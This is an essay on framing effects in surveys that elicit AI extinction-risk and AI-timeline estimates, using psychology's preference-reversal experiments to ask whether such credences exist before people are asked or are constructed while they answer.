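# Framing effects in AI risk and timeline estimates, and whether they show that credences are constructed

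## What it means for a credence to be constructed

A framing effect is a systematic difference in people's answers caused by the way a question is put, when the different versions seem to ask the same thing. Surveys about artificial intelligence have found several, some of them very large. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described one. Several hundred members of the public gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. When researchers showed the same people the probabilities of some rare events and asked again, the median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times smaller.

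The two numbers probably don't both reflect what these people thought. Perhaps one does, or perhaps the respondents had no probability in mind for extinction from AI until someone asked for one. Psychologists who studied preferences came to think that people often have no preference ready and construct one while answering. The same may be true of beliefs about AI.

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1, so someone who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5. *Elicitation* is any procedure for getting a person to state a probability, a date or a preference. Procedures differ in *wording* (how they describe the event) and *format* (the kind of answer they request, such as a percentage, odds or a year). *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) gives an example in which only the format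 differs: a 5% chance of death, a 1 in 20 chance of death, and 5 deaths in every 100 people treated.

*Procedure invariance* is the requirement that equivalent ways of asking yield the same answer. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), illustrates it with weighing. The same object comes out heavier whether two objects are compared on a pan balance or weighed one at a time on a sliding scale. Preferences often violate procedure invariance. Slovic's review is mostly about preferences, but he thinks people often construct beliefs during elicitation too. A *constructed credence*, then, is a probability that a person forms while answering a question, with no matching degree of belief held beforehand.

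### Three things "no stable credence" can mean

The claim that people have no stable credence about AI could mean that their number changes over time, that it changes with how the question is asked, or that they had no number before they were asked. People confuse these three meanings, but each can be true while the other two are false.

A credence that changes over time is not necessarily constructed. A careful forecaster might move from 10% to 20% in March only because she learned something from the news. On any given day, she would give the same answer as a percentage, as odds or in any other form, and she had the number before anyone asked.

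Suppose a man who is bad with fractions has believed for years that a certain risk is 0.2%. He writes 0.2% when asked for a percentage, but always writes 1 in 50, instead of 1 in 500, when asked for odds. His answer depends on the format, even though he held the belief before he was asked and it has not changed.

The remaining case is a number that did not exist beforehand and is nevertheless perfectly steady. Ask a woman who has never thought about it for the chance that three fair coins all land heads. She multiplies and says 1 in 8. She will say 12.5% if you want a percentage, and she will say it again next year. She built the answer on the spot, but since everyone who builds it correctly gets the same result, no survey would ever catch her out. (Some philosophers would say that her readiness to reach 1 in 8 already counts as a credence. That dispute is about what a credence is, and the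 coin example cannot settle it.)

So a credence can be sensitive to how the question is asked without being constructed, and inferring construction from sensitivity requires an argument.

### The argument from mismatched answers

The argument runs like this:

1. If a person holds a credence in a claim, she gives matching answers to equivalent questions about that claim.
2. People give answers that do not match when researchers put equivalent questions to them about AI.
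3. So these people held no credence in those claims about AI.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Both are open to attack.

Premise 1 does not allow for someone who holds a belief but reports it badly, like the man with his fractions. This kind of mistake is common enough that *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* warns that readers comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may take the bigger denominator for the bigger risk. The premise also depends on a credence being a single number. A person whose belief covers a range could give two different answers within that range and report her belief faithfully both times.

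Premise 2 is harder to establish than it looks, because the questions have to be about the same event and the person has to have the same information when she answers each of them. Karger's respondents did not have the same information. Between the 2% answer and the 1 in 30 million answer, they saw a list of events with their odds, including death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million), and some of them may have learned from it what a small probability looks like. The mismatch also has to occur within one person, so a difference between two groups is not enough.

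Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the respondent had no credence before she was asked. On the constructive view, she also assembled her stated number from cues in the question and whatever she recalled at that moment.

### Report, credence, bias and noise

A simple measurement model makes the disagreement more exact:

report = credence + format bias + noise

In this model, a person's credence is the same in every format, and a format's bias shifts everyone's answer the same way. Noise is the remaining variation between answers, and it averages out to zero. Adding and subtracting raw probabilities can give results below 0 or above 1, so the model works better on log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). On that scale, 2% is about −3.9 and 1 in 30 million is about −17.2.

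Suppose the same person answers in two formats and we subtract one report from the other. The credence appears in both, so it cancels. What remains is the difference between the two format biases, plus noise. For the typical respondent in Karger's survey that would be a difference of about 13.3 units, if the model holds and if the list of rare events taught nobody anything. The size of a framing effect is therefore an estimate of bias, and by itself it carries no information about whether a credence exists. A 600,000-fold gap and a twofold gap are equally compatible with one. (At 600,000-fold, admittedly, one starts to wonder what the credence is doing.)

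The subtraction also does not show which format is biased. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and got later dates with one format than with another. They write that they do not know which format is more accurate, and they average the two with equal weight. Under the model, that average matches the underlying credences only if the two biases are equal and opposite.

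Comparing answers across people does give information about their credences. If each person's credence influences both of her answers, people who give high answers in one format should tend to give high answers in the other. The strength of this correlation depends on how much people's credences differ compared with the noise in their answers. If everyone held nearly the same credence, the two sets of answers would hardly correlate, even though the credences were real.

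The constructed view denies that the first term on the right-hand side exists. People give a report in each format, but no single quantity underlies both reports. "Bias" then loses its meaning, because there is nothing for the answer to be biased away from. Slovic borrows a joke from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires. The first calls the pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third insists that "they ain't nothing till I call them." The measurement model describes the first umpire, who may see poorly but has a pitch in front of him.

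### What groups can show and what individuals can show

Grace and colleagues used a *between-subjects design*, in which different people receive different versions of the question. They asked researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the *fixed-probabilities format*, respondents stated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. In the *fixed-years format*, respondents stated the probability that HLMI would have happened by each of three future years. The answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Each researcher saw only one format throughout the survey, so nobody gave both answers.

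Comparisons like this can produce contradictions that no one involved believes. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, asked people to rate on a slider how large a single number is. Those who saw −2 rated it larger, on average, than other people rated 2, and those who saw 9 rated it larger than others rated 009. Presumably all of them knew that 2 is more than −2. People probably compare a negative number with other negative numbers, and a number with leading zeros with numbers in the hundreds. This applies only partly to probabilities, because "50%" has a fixed meaning and "large" does not. But the description of an event, like a number, can still bring different things to mind in different groups.

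In a *within-subjects design*, the same people answer more than one version of a question. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) used this design in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, asking 1,147 people about quantities such as the dollar's price in rubles. In one format, respondents spread 100 percentage points over ranges of values. In the other, they received percentages and filled in the values. Everyone answered the same two sets of questions in the first survey and again in the fifth, with the formats swapped. This design can show whether the same person's answers differ between formats, but people may remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent, or may have learned something between surveys.

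The difference matters because group results can look identical even when the individual answers are very different. The five people below, who estimate how many years remain until HLMI is 50% likely, are invented, but their medians are realistic. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates raw survey data in which the median answer for the 50% point was 20 years in the fixed-probabilities format. In the fixed-years format, the median probability reached 50% only at 40 years.

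| Person | Fixed-probabilities format | Fixed-years format, ranks kept | Fixed-years format, ranks shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 16 | 70 |
| Ben | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Chloe | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Dev | 35 | 70 | 120 |
| Eli | 60 | 120 | 24 |
| **Median** | **20** | **40** | **40** |

The last two columns contain the same five numbers, so their medians, means and spreads are the same, and researchers could not distinguish them with a between-subjects survey.

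When the ranks are kept, every answer doubles from one format to the other. Anyone who knows Ana's answer in one format can work out her answer in the other, and a natural interpretation is that each person has a view about HLMI which one or both formats lengthen or shorten. That interpretation fails when the ranks are shuffled. Ana goes from the earliest date to the second latest, and Eli moves in the opposite direction from the group, from 60 years to 24. The rank correlation between the two formats is exactly zero, so a person's place in one column doesn't predict their place in the other, and no correction for the format would reconcile the answers. Only the shuffled case suggests that neither Ana nor Eli has a single credence behind both answers.

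A change in the ranking suggests that the credences were constructed, but doesn't prove it. Five people is a very small sample, and a lot of noise, or a format that pushes different people in different directions, would shuffle the ranks even if everyone had a firm credence. A stable ranking doesn't prove that credences are firm either. Ana might be excitable and construct an early date from scratch every time she hears the question, and Eli might be gloomy and construct a late one.

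### What each explanation predicts

An exchange from the 80,000 Hours interview shows how hard it is to tell from a single case why someone's estimate changed. Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a given American dies of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez asked whether that meant over a lifetime, then guessed lower than 1 in a million. Karger mentioned that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does, and said 1 in 70,000. She may have had a fair sense of the risk from the start but attached the wrong number to it. She may have been unsure what period the question covered, or had only a vague idea that spanned both answers, or had no idea until she started comparing stings with lightning. Or she may have learned a fact and updated. The first four explanations each have a counterpart in the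 debate about AI forecasts, and they lead to different expectations about larger datasets.

If the problem is *biased reporting*, people have a real credence and the format distorts their report of it. Apart from noise, ranks should stay the same when the format changes, and a correction developed on some questions should work on others of the same kind. But not every proposed bias is plausible. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers (2025), Katja Grace considers whether respondents who say 5% might mean a much smaller number, because being asked for a percentage makes them think in whole numbers. Grace doubts this, because someone whose real guess is 0.0001% and who wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would write 5.

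If *ambiguous questions* explain the gap, people have credences about several events and take the two versions to be asking about different ones. The gap should then shrink when researchers define the event more carefully, and respondents who explain their answers should turn out to have been describing different events. Grace and colleagues raise this possibility for another of their results. Respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL), in which every occupation could be automated, only by 2116. Some may have taken FAOL to require that employers adopt the machines, although the question told them to ignore adoption. Ambiguity is a much weaker explanation of the gap between 17 and 34 years, because both groups read the same definition of HLMI and only the kind of answer differed.

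An *indeterminate credence* is a state of belief that no single number represents correctly, though a range or set of numbers may. On this account, people already have such a belief when they take the survey, and different formats lead them to report different points within it. Their answers should vary, but within limits. A woman whose range runs from 1% to 20% might say 2% on one form and 15% on another, but she should never say 60%, and she should always rate the event as less likely than heads on a coin toss. David Krantz, quoted by Slovic, made a similar suggestion about preferences, that people may be able to put their options in only a partial order. The account has trouble with the opening example, because a range that includes both 2% and 1 in 30 million means little more than "unlikely."

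If people *construct* the number, their estimates should change with the materials they are given, such as the examples on the page. Karger's team later removed the lowest reference probabilities from its list and found that several respondents were choosing whatever lowest number was listed. We would expect this if they were constructing their answers, but Karger points out that they may only have been trying to convey that they think the risk is very low, which would be biased reporting rather than construction.

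Construction should also be most common on unfamiliar questions and rarer among people who have already worked out a view, since they can recall their earlier number. This complicates within-subjects studies, because answering the first question may create the credence that the respondent reports in answer to the second. A respondent who constructs an estimate of 10% on Monday and remembers it on Tuesday will give matching answers, and by Tuesday she does hold that credence.

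## The preference experiments behind the argument

Much of the case for construction rests on gambling experiments that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began in the 1960s. They had noticed that people go mostly by the probabilities when they choose between bets, and mostly by the sums of money when they put a price on a bet. If so, someone could choose one bet yet price the other higher, which psychologists call a *preference reversal*.

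### One student and two bets

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets to produce it. One bet in each pair, the safe bet, has a high chance of a modest win. The other, the long shot, has a lower chance of a big win. In this pair the stakes are points, which the experimenter later exchanged for money:

| | Chance of winning | Win | Chance of losing | Loss | Average result |
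|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe bet** | 35/36 | 400 | 1/36 | 100 | 386 |
| **Long shot** | 11/36 | 1,600 | 25/36 | 150 | 385 |

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, so it is reasonable to prefer either one. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one college student chose the safe bet all three times he saw the pair. He also stated, three times for each bet, the price at which he would be equally happy to sell it or play it. He said 400 points every time for the safe bet, which is the most it can pay, and 500, then 650, then 550 for the long shot.

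So he would rather play the safe bet, but he says the long shot is worth more. Someone who sticks to both answers can lose money indefinitely through what economists call a money pump. Suppose the experimenter owns both bets. The student buys the long shot for 550 points, his latest price. He swaps it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and then sells the safe bet back for his price of 400. The experimenter has both bets again, the student is 150 points poorer, and they can repeat the trades.

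Lichtenstein and Slovic think the two tasks lead people to reason differently. A person pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount she could win and adjusts downwards for everything else, usually by too little. This hardly affects her price for the safe bet, because 400 is already close to the right answer, but for the long shot she starts at 1,600 and needs to adjust much further. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point, so the odds count for more.

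Some participants described this themselves. One said of his methods for pricing and choosing that "they're two different models" and that he wouldn't change them. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 people in their most careful experiment and pressed them to remove the inconsistency. Six gave way after a little persuasion, three gave way only after hearing about the money pump, and two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt. Because the interviewer had become steadily more directive, the nine who gave way may have settled on an answer that would end the conversation, so their changes don't show that they had a real preference and had misreported it.

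### Carelessness, low stakes and psychologists

In the first of the 1971 experiments, 173 students made imaginary choices between safe bets and long shots, then named a selling price for each bet. Of these, 127 reversed their preference every time they had chosen the safe bet, pricing the long shot higher. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it.

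Random mistakes would also produce some reversals, so Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out how many. Suppose that *p* is the probability that someone truly prefers the safe bet, in both tasks, and that people sometimes report the opposite of what they prefer. The error rate can differ between choosing and pricing. Now sort the answers into four groups:

- *a*: chose the safe bet and priced it higher (8.5% of answers)
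- *b*: chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher (42.5%)
- *c*: chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher (3.1%)
- *d*: chose the long shot and priced it higher (45.9%)

If mistakes are the whole story, the error rates cancel and

*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / [(*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*)].

The left-hand side is at most 0.25, when *p* is one half. The data require about 0.295, so no value of *p* fits. Even if we set *p* to one half and attribute the excess to chance, the model implies that *b* and *c* should be equal, but *b* is about fourteen times as large. In terms of the measurement model for credences, noise alone cannot explain these results. Either there is a bias that depends on the task, or there is no single preference behind both answers.

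Indifference doesn't easily explain the reversals either. Students rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, from 1 for "slight" to 4 for "very strong". When they had chosen the safe bet, their average rating was 3.10 if they later reversed and 3.06 if they didn't.

People reversed less often in a second experiment, which asked for the most they would pay to play a bet instead of the least they would sell it for. Selling prices for long shots had averaged $3.56 above the bets' expected value, while buying prices, for a different set of bets, averaged 4 cents below it.

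The subjects in these experiments were all students, and most weren't playing for real money. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, therefore repeated the experiment on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran the game and 44 people gambled with their own money. The players chose the safe bet 229 times and later priced the long shot higher in 185 of those cases, or 81%. The game also included bets that lose money on average. In 76% of the cases where players chose the losing long shot over its safer partner, they then priced it as the worse of the two. They fixed on the large possible loss and offered too much to be rid of the bet. If players had been inflating their prices to get a better deal, or to keep more bets to play, reversals among the losing bets should have been less common.

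In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott described experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Slovic, they drew up thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts and designed their experiments around them. They paid people for good decisions, let them say they were indifferent, and controlled for income and for the order of the tasks. One of the thirteen was that the earlier experimenters had been psychologists, which might have made participants behave oddly, so economists ran the sessions. The reversals persisted, and Collins and James (2015) likewise describe the effect as robust to all of Grether and Plott's changes.

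In a stronger attempt to eliminate preference reversals, one economist put the cash on the desk in front of the participants, which lowered the rate somewhat. Researchers finally succeeded with a market in which people faced the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent. Slovic writes that two teams eradicated reversals this way, but Collins and James say only that Grether's later work with James Cox, one of the two studies, reduced them.

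### From a biased report to no preference at all

The baseball umpires come from Tversky and Thaler's 1990 discussion of these results, where each umpire represents a view about values. On one view, values exist, like body temperature, and people report them as well as they can, possibly with bias. On another, people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The last is the constructive view, which Tversky and Thaler thought fitted the research best.

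Preference reversals are clear evidence against the view that people know their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table. They less clearly rule out the view that preferences exist, as body temperature does, and that people report them with some bias. A thermometer that reads high in one armpit will give inconsistent readings even though the patient has a definite temperature. Slovic describes a 1990 experiment in which he, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman looked for the source of the inconsistency. They added a sum of cash to the usual pair of bets and had people choose between the cash and each bet. Only 10% of the reversals came from circular preferences, where someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The other 90% came from a mismatch between choosing and pricing. The largest cause was overpricing of the long shot, which accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals.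 Someone who holds the second view would say that people have preferences and that pricing distorts them.

In their casino report, Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that the strain of combining different kinds of information can make people use shortcuts that do an injustice to their "underlying system of values". By 1995 Slovic preferred to say that people often construct their preferences on the spot. The original data had not changed, so the new interpretation must rest on something other than those data.

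The argument that preferences are constructed rests mostly on how many different procedures give conflicting results. In one problem that Slovic reviews, people chose between two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life, and 67% chose that one. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Because different people did the two tasks, the comparison cannot show that any one person was inconsistent. In another study, 41% of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer. If every procedure puts the options in a different order, it is hard to tell which one measures the true preference. Together, these results are a reasonable argument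 for construction, but no single experiment in the review rules out a real preference that several procedures distort in different ways.

### How much of this was about beliefs?

Slovic extends the conclusion to beliefs, but almost none of his evidence is about them. In the experiments he reviews, people chose, priced, rated or matched options such as gambles, delayed payments, typists, baseball players and clean air. Nobody had to say how likely anything was. Participants in the gambling experiments were told the probabilities and only had to decide what to do with them, so the results don't show what people do when they also have to estimate the probabilities.

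The extension to beliefs was deliberate. *Behavioral Decision Research* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1992) also covers beliefs in its review of constructive processes, along with the strategies people use to assess uncertainty. One of the mechanisms Slovic discusses could plausibly apply to beliefs too. On the *compatibility hypothesis*, people give more weight to information in the same units as the answer, so dollar prizes count for more when the answer is a dollar price. When experimenters replaced the cash prizes with non-cash ones, such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, preference reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur without gambles. When people were offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash value on the later one.

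Perhaps forecasters focus on dates when asked for a year and on how likely the event is when asked for a percentage. This is a guess by analogy, and testing it requires experiments in which people state probabilities themselves.

### Conditions that favour construction

Slovic's claim that people construct their preferences covers only judgments and choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about careers, houses and surgery. His clearest case is surveys that ask what people would pay to protect a wetland or clean up a river, since few respondents have ever bought such things. The market experiments suggest further limits, because the reversals faded when people repeated the task, got feedback and lost money by being inconsistent.

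Extinction from AI is an important and complex subject, and most of the public is not used to estimating its probability. Forecasters get almost no feedback, because anyone who gives a probability for extinction by 2100 will wait decades to learn whether it happened, and nobody will be left to score the forecast if it does. Inconsistency is equally hard to penalize, because a person who bets on extinction can never collect. Feedback on timelines is a little better. A forecast for HLMI could come due within a respondent's lifetime, and narrower forecasts, such as when a system will pass a particular test, come due soon enough to learn from.

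AI researchers are the obvious exception on familiarity, since they know the technology well. But people can know a subject well without being used to expressing their beliefs about it as probabilities, and even practice with odds doesn't guarantee consistency. Seven of the 44 players at the Four Queens worked as dealers in Las Vegas. Among the 33 players who could have reversed in either direction with the favourable bets, 28 made the predicted reversal more often than the opposite one. Lichtenstein and Slovic don't report the dealers' results separately, so these figures don't show how dealers as a group performed.

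AI risk therefore meets all the conditions for most of the public, and all except unfamiliarity for the researchers. Both groups probably construct their credences about it, though psychologists worked out the conditions by studying choices and prices rather than credences.

### What practice does

Plott failed to eliminate preference reversals in 1979 and later took the view that preferences are "discovered", meaning that people have them from the start and practice brings their answers into line with them. The market experiments fit this view, but they also fit a more mundane explanation, in which people who keep losing money learn to give consistent answers, whether or not they had preferences to discover.

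Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, take the middle position that people construct preferences when a kind of choice is new to them and gradually develop stable ones. In one of their experiments, 39 students each made 12 choices among sets of three microwave ovens, then rated all six ovens in the study. Hoeffler and Ariely counted a violation whenever a student had picked an oven that she later rated below one of the alternatives. Violations fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second.

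That is an improvement, but the preferences were still not very stable. Picking ovens at random would produce violations about two-thirds of the time. The later choices were also closer in time to the ratings, so they might agree better simply because the students remembered them.

Another of their experiments is more worrying for anyone who judges a credence by how confident its owner feels. Students chose between unpleasant noises, each with a loudness, a duration and a number of points as compensation. Some had first practised on hard choices with real trade-offs, and others on easy ones where one noise was plainly the better deal. The easy-choice group went on to express stronger preferences, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their total number of violations. This result also weakens the evidence against indifference in the 1971 experiment, which relied on students' own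 ratings of how strong their preferences were.

Some evidence suggests that people have preferences they return to. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked 28 students to rate features of a job, such as a private office or a short commute, before they knew of any offers. The students then chose between two jobs and rated the features again. This time they rated the features of the job they had chosen higher and those of the job they had turned down lower. A week later, the desirability ratings had returned to about where they started. In a second experiment, with 82 students, the shift faded within 15 minutes.

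If the decision had created the students' preferences from nothing, it is hard to see why those preferences would later return to where they started. The students may have been remembering their first answers, especially after only 15 minutes, but the simplest interpretation is that they had moderately stable preferences and temporarily shifted them to make a decision easier. Simon and colleagues note that earlier studies found similar shifts in factual inferences, so beliefs may shift in the same way. For AI forecasts, this would be an awkward intermediate case, in which a person has a credence but the number she states depends partly on the occasion.

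Whether to call such a number constructed depends on the definition. Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2011), in *Values and preferences*, distinguish two. If "constructed" means that a preference changes with the context, they think people always construct their preferences, because context affects nearly every part of judging and choosing. If it means that people calculate the preference while choosing, they do so to varying degrees, depending on their goals, experience and cognitive limits. Under the first definition, the thesis that credences are constructed is true but fairly trivial, since any survey in which AI forecasts change with the format would establish it.

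### Where beliefs differ from tastes

The older assumption was that people have fairly well-defined values and that careful questioning will bring them out. *Knowing What You Want*, by Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, called this an article of faith. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) compare it to archaeology. They think measuring preferences is usually closer to architecture, and they propose a "building code" of guidelines for avoiding faults in the construction. Slovic describes a similar proposal for environmental surveys, in which the interviewer would help people break a complicated value into parts and combine them in a defensible way.

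It is less clear that architecture is a good model for beliefs, because a belief is right or wrong depending on the facts, and a taste need not be. But this difference doesn't by itself protect credences from the argument. There is a fact about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, however a survey words the question, yet the person answering may have no opinion on it. If anything, the comparison with gambling makes construction more likely for AI. The student with the two bets knew every probability and payoff and had to consult only his own liking for each bet, and he still put them in two different orders. A person answering a question about AI has to estimate the probability as well.

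Even if people construct their credences as they do their preferences, credences can still be inaccurate. Hoeffler and Ariely point out that many drinkers start with light, sweet beers and come to prefer bitter ones, and nobody would say their earlier preference was mistaken. But a person who puts extinction from AI at 2% on one form and at 1 in 30 million on another, with the same evidence, cannot treat both as good estimates of the same event. At least one is a poor guide to what will happen, even if she made up both on the spot. A building code for credences would therefore need to aim at accuracy as well as coherence. For questions that resolve soon enough, researchers can check accuracy by scoring large numbers of forecasts. They have no comparable way to score a preference, such as the student's preference for the long shot.

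## Surveys that ask for AI timelines in different ways

Unlike the gambling experiments, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI asks AI researchers to state probabilities themselves. Katja Grace of AI Impacts led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her team asks similar questions in different ways to see whether the answers change, and has found that they do.

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published the year before at one of five major AI conferences or in a leading machine learning journal, and paid participants $50 each. About 15% took part, giving 2,778 respondents, compared with 738 in 2022. A journal published the full results in October 2025. That year, AI Impacts still described the 2024 results as "coming soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, relies on the 2023 figure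 for HLMI.

The respondents know the technology well, but only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would be developed. Many may have had no date in mind before taking the survey.

### One format per person

Grace and colleagues randomly gave half the respondents the fixed-probabilities format and half the fixed-years format. The fixed years were usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. For HLMI, the last was 40 years, because an earlier survey had used 40 by mistake and the team kept it for consistency. Other surveys use both formats, including a 2024 survey on when AI systems might have subjective experience.

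The formats were assigned at random, so the two halves should hold much the same views, and a large difference between their answers must come from the format. But each person used the same format for every milestone, to avoid confusion, so the survey cannot show whether anyone's place in the ranking would change with the format.

The fixed-years format produced later dates than the fixed-probabilities format in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2023, the forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 34 years away in the fixed-years format and 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities format. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year fall in the forecast from both formats combined, which went from 37 years in the 2022 survey to 24 in the 2023 survey. The surveys were more than a year apart, and AI progress in that period, which included the launch of ChatGPT, was unusually fast.

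But the answers respond to developments in AI as well as to the format of the question. Even the later of the two 2023 dates was earlier than the combined forecast from 2022.

### The raw answers about HLMI

The figures of 17 and 34 years come from curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to the answers and then averaged. Adamczewski went back to what people typed. These are the median answers for HLMI in 2023:

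| Years from the survey | Fixed-probabilities format | Fixed-years format |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | |
| 10 | | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | |

One group's median year can be compared with another group's median probability. If half the people in one group say that HLMI becomes 50% likely within 20 years, then half of them are committed to a probability of at least 50% at the 20-year mark. Half of the other group, asked directly about the 20-year mark, said 30% or less.

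The dates differ by a factor of two at both probabilities we can compare in the table. The fixed-probabilities group gave 5 years for 10% and 20 years for 50%, while the other group's answers put those probabilities at 10 and 40 years. At 20 years, the gap between the groups is about 0.85 in log-odds. We can estimate the gap at other dates by drawing straight lines between the fixed-probabilities answers. This gives about 23% at 10 years and 77% at 40 years, compared with the other group's 10% and 50%, so the log-odds gaps are 1.0 and 1.2.

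The format shifts the typical answer by roughly one unit of log-odds throughout, as the simple model with a constant format bias predicts. This is much smaller than the 13.3 units that separated the public's two estimates of extinction risk. The pattern fits the biased-reporting explanation quite well, but it doesn't rule out construction, because the medians would look the same if people built their answers from scratch and one format consistently pushed them towards earlier dates.

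The format effect is also small compared with the differences between people who used the same format. In the fixed-years group, the middle 70% of answers for the 20-year mark ran from 4% to 75%. These researchers may hold very different credences, in which case people who took the survey in both formats should mostly keep their rank, because a one-unit shift is too small to reorder such a widely spread group. Or much of the spread may be noise, and a researcher who said 4% might have said 40% on another day.

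Similar gaps appear for narrower milestones. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% of respondents put the 50% point earlier than 2043.

### Some people misread the question

A milestone that is feasible in 10 years is still feasible in 20, so the probabilities should never fall as the dates get later. About 200 respondents gave at least one set of answers in which the probabilities fell, and Grace and colleagues discarded those sets. They also discarded sets that added up to 100% if the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere, because that suggested the person was still misunderstanding the question.

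Presumably some of these people were dividing 100% among the three dates, as if asked which was most likely. This matters for the format effect because it can make a researcher look far more doubtful about HLMI than she is. Suppose she believes the chance is 20% within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 40. If she reports only the probability added in each interval, she writes 20%, 30% and 40%. Those numbers rise and add up to 90%, so neither filter would catch her.

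Too few people probably made this mistake to explain the whole gap, since Grace and colleagues removed only about 3% of answers for falling probabilities. But any such mistakes that remained in the data would push the fixed-years dates later, even though the people who made them held definite credences.

### Full automation of labor

For FAOL, the milestone at which every occupation could be automated, the median answers look quite different:

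| Years from the survey | Fixed-probabilities format | Fixed-years format |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | | 0% |
| 20 | | 2% |
| 40 | 10% | |
| 50 | | 10% |
| 70 | 50% | |
| 100 | 90% | |

The two formats give similar estimates for a 10% chance of FAOL, at 40 and 50 years. The longer estimate is only 25% longer than the shorter one, whereas for HLMI it was twice as long. This might suggest that the format matters less for FAOL.

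The conclusion depends on measuring the gap in years. A straight line between the fixed-probabilities answers gives about 23% at 50 years, where the fixed-years group said 10%. Those are the same two numbers as for HLMI at 10 years. The fixed-probabilities answers take 15 years to climb from 10% to 50% for HLMI and 30 years for FAOL, so a given difference in probability covers twice as many years. (The straight lines are crude, and the exact match is a coincidence of round numbers, but the general point survives a better curve.)

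No direct comparison is possible at the 50% level because the fixed-years form stops at 50 years, where the median respondent gave a probability of only 10%. Someone who expects FAOL in 70 years can only enter low probabilities on this form, so any 50% date for her has to be extrapolated beyond her last answer.

### Are HLMI and FAOL the same event?

The best-known framing effect in the survey comes from wording. Grace and colleagues' combined forecast gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, and in all three published surveys the gap was more than sixty years. The raw medians show that it doesn't depend on the format. This is how many years people thought it would take to reach a 10% chance:

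| | Fixed-probabilities format | Fixed-years format |
|---|---|---|
| **HLMI** | 5 | 10 |
| **FAOL** | 40 | 50 |

Changing the wording multiplies the estimated time to AI by eight in one format and by five in the other, while changing the format at most doubles it.

The order of the dates is stranger than the gap between them. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so once such machines exist, FAOL has already happened or is close. FAOL could come first, if some human tasks belong to no occupation, but it should not come seventy years later.

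The two questions also differed in other ways, which Grace and colleagues list themselves, so this is not strong evidence of inconsistency.

Only the HLMI question told people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents who fear a war or some other collapse should therefore give later dates for FAOL. We can work out how much they would have to fear it. In the fixed-years format, the median probability within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Suppose that the two are really the same event, that a disruption would prevent it completely, and that *d* is the probability of such a disruption. Then

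0.02 = (1 − *d*) × 0.30,

and *d* is about 93%. Using mean answers instead, which were 34.7% and 12.3%, *d* comes to about 65%. If AI could still advance after a disruption, *d* would have to be higher still. It is hard to believe that AI researchers in general think science will probably collapse within 20 years, so the instruction can explain only a small part of the gap.

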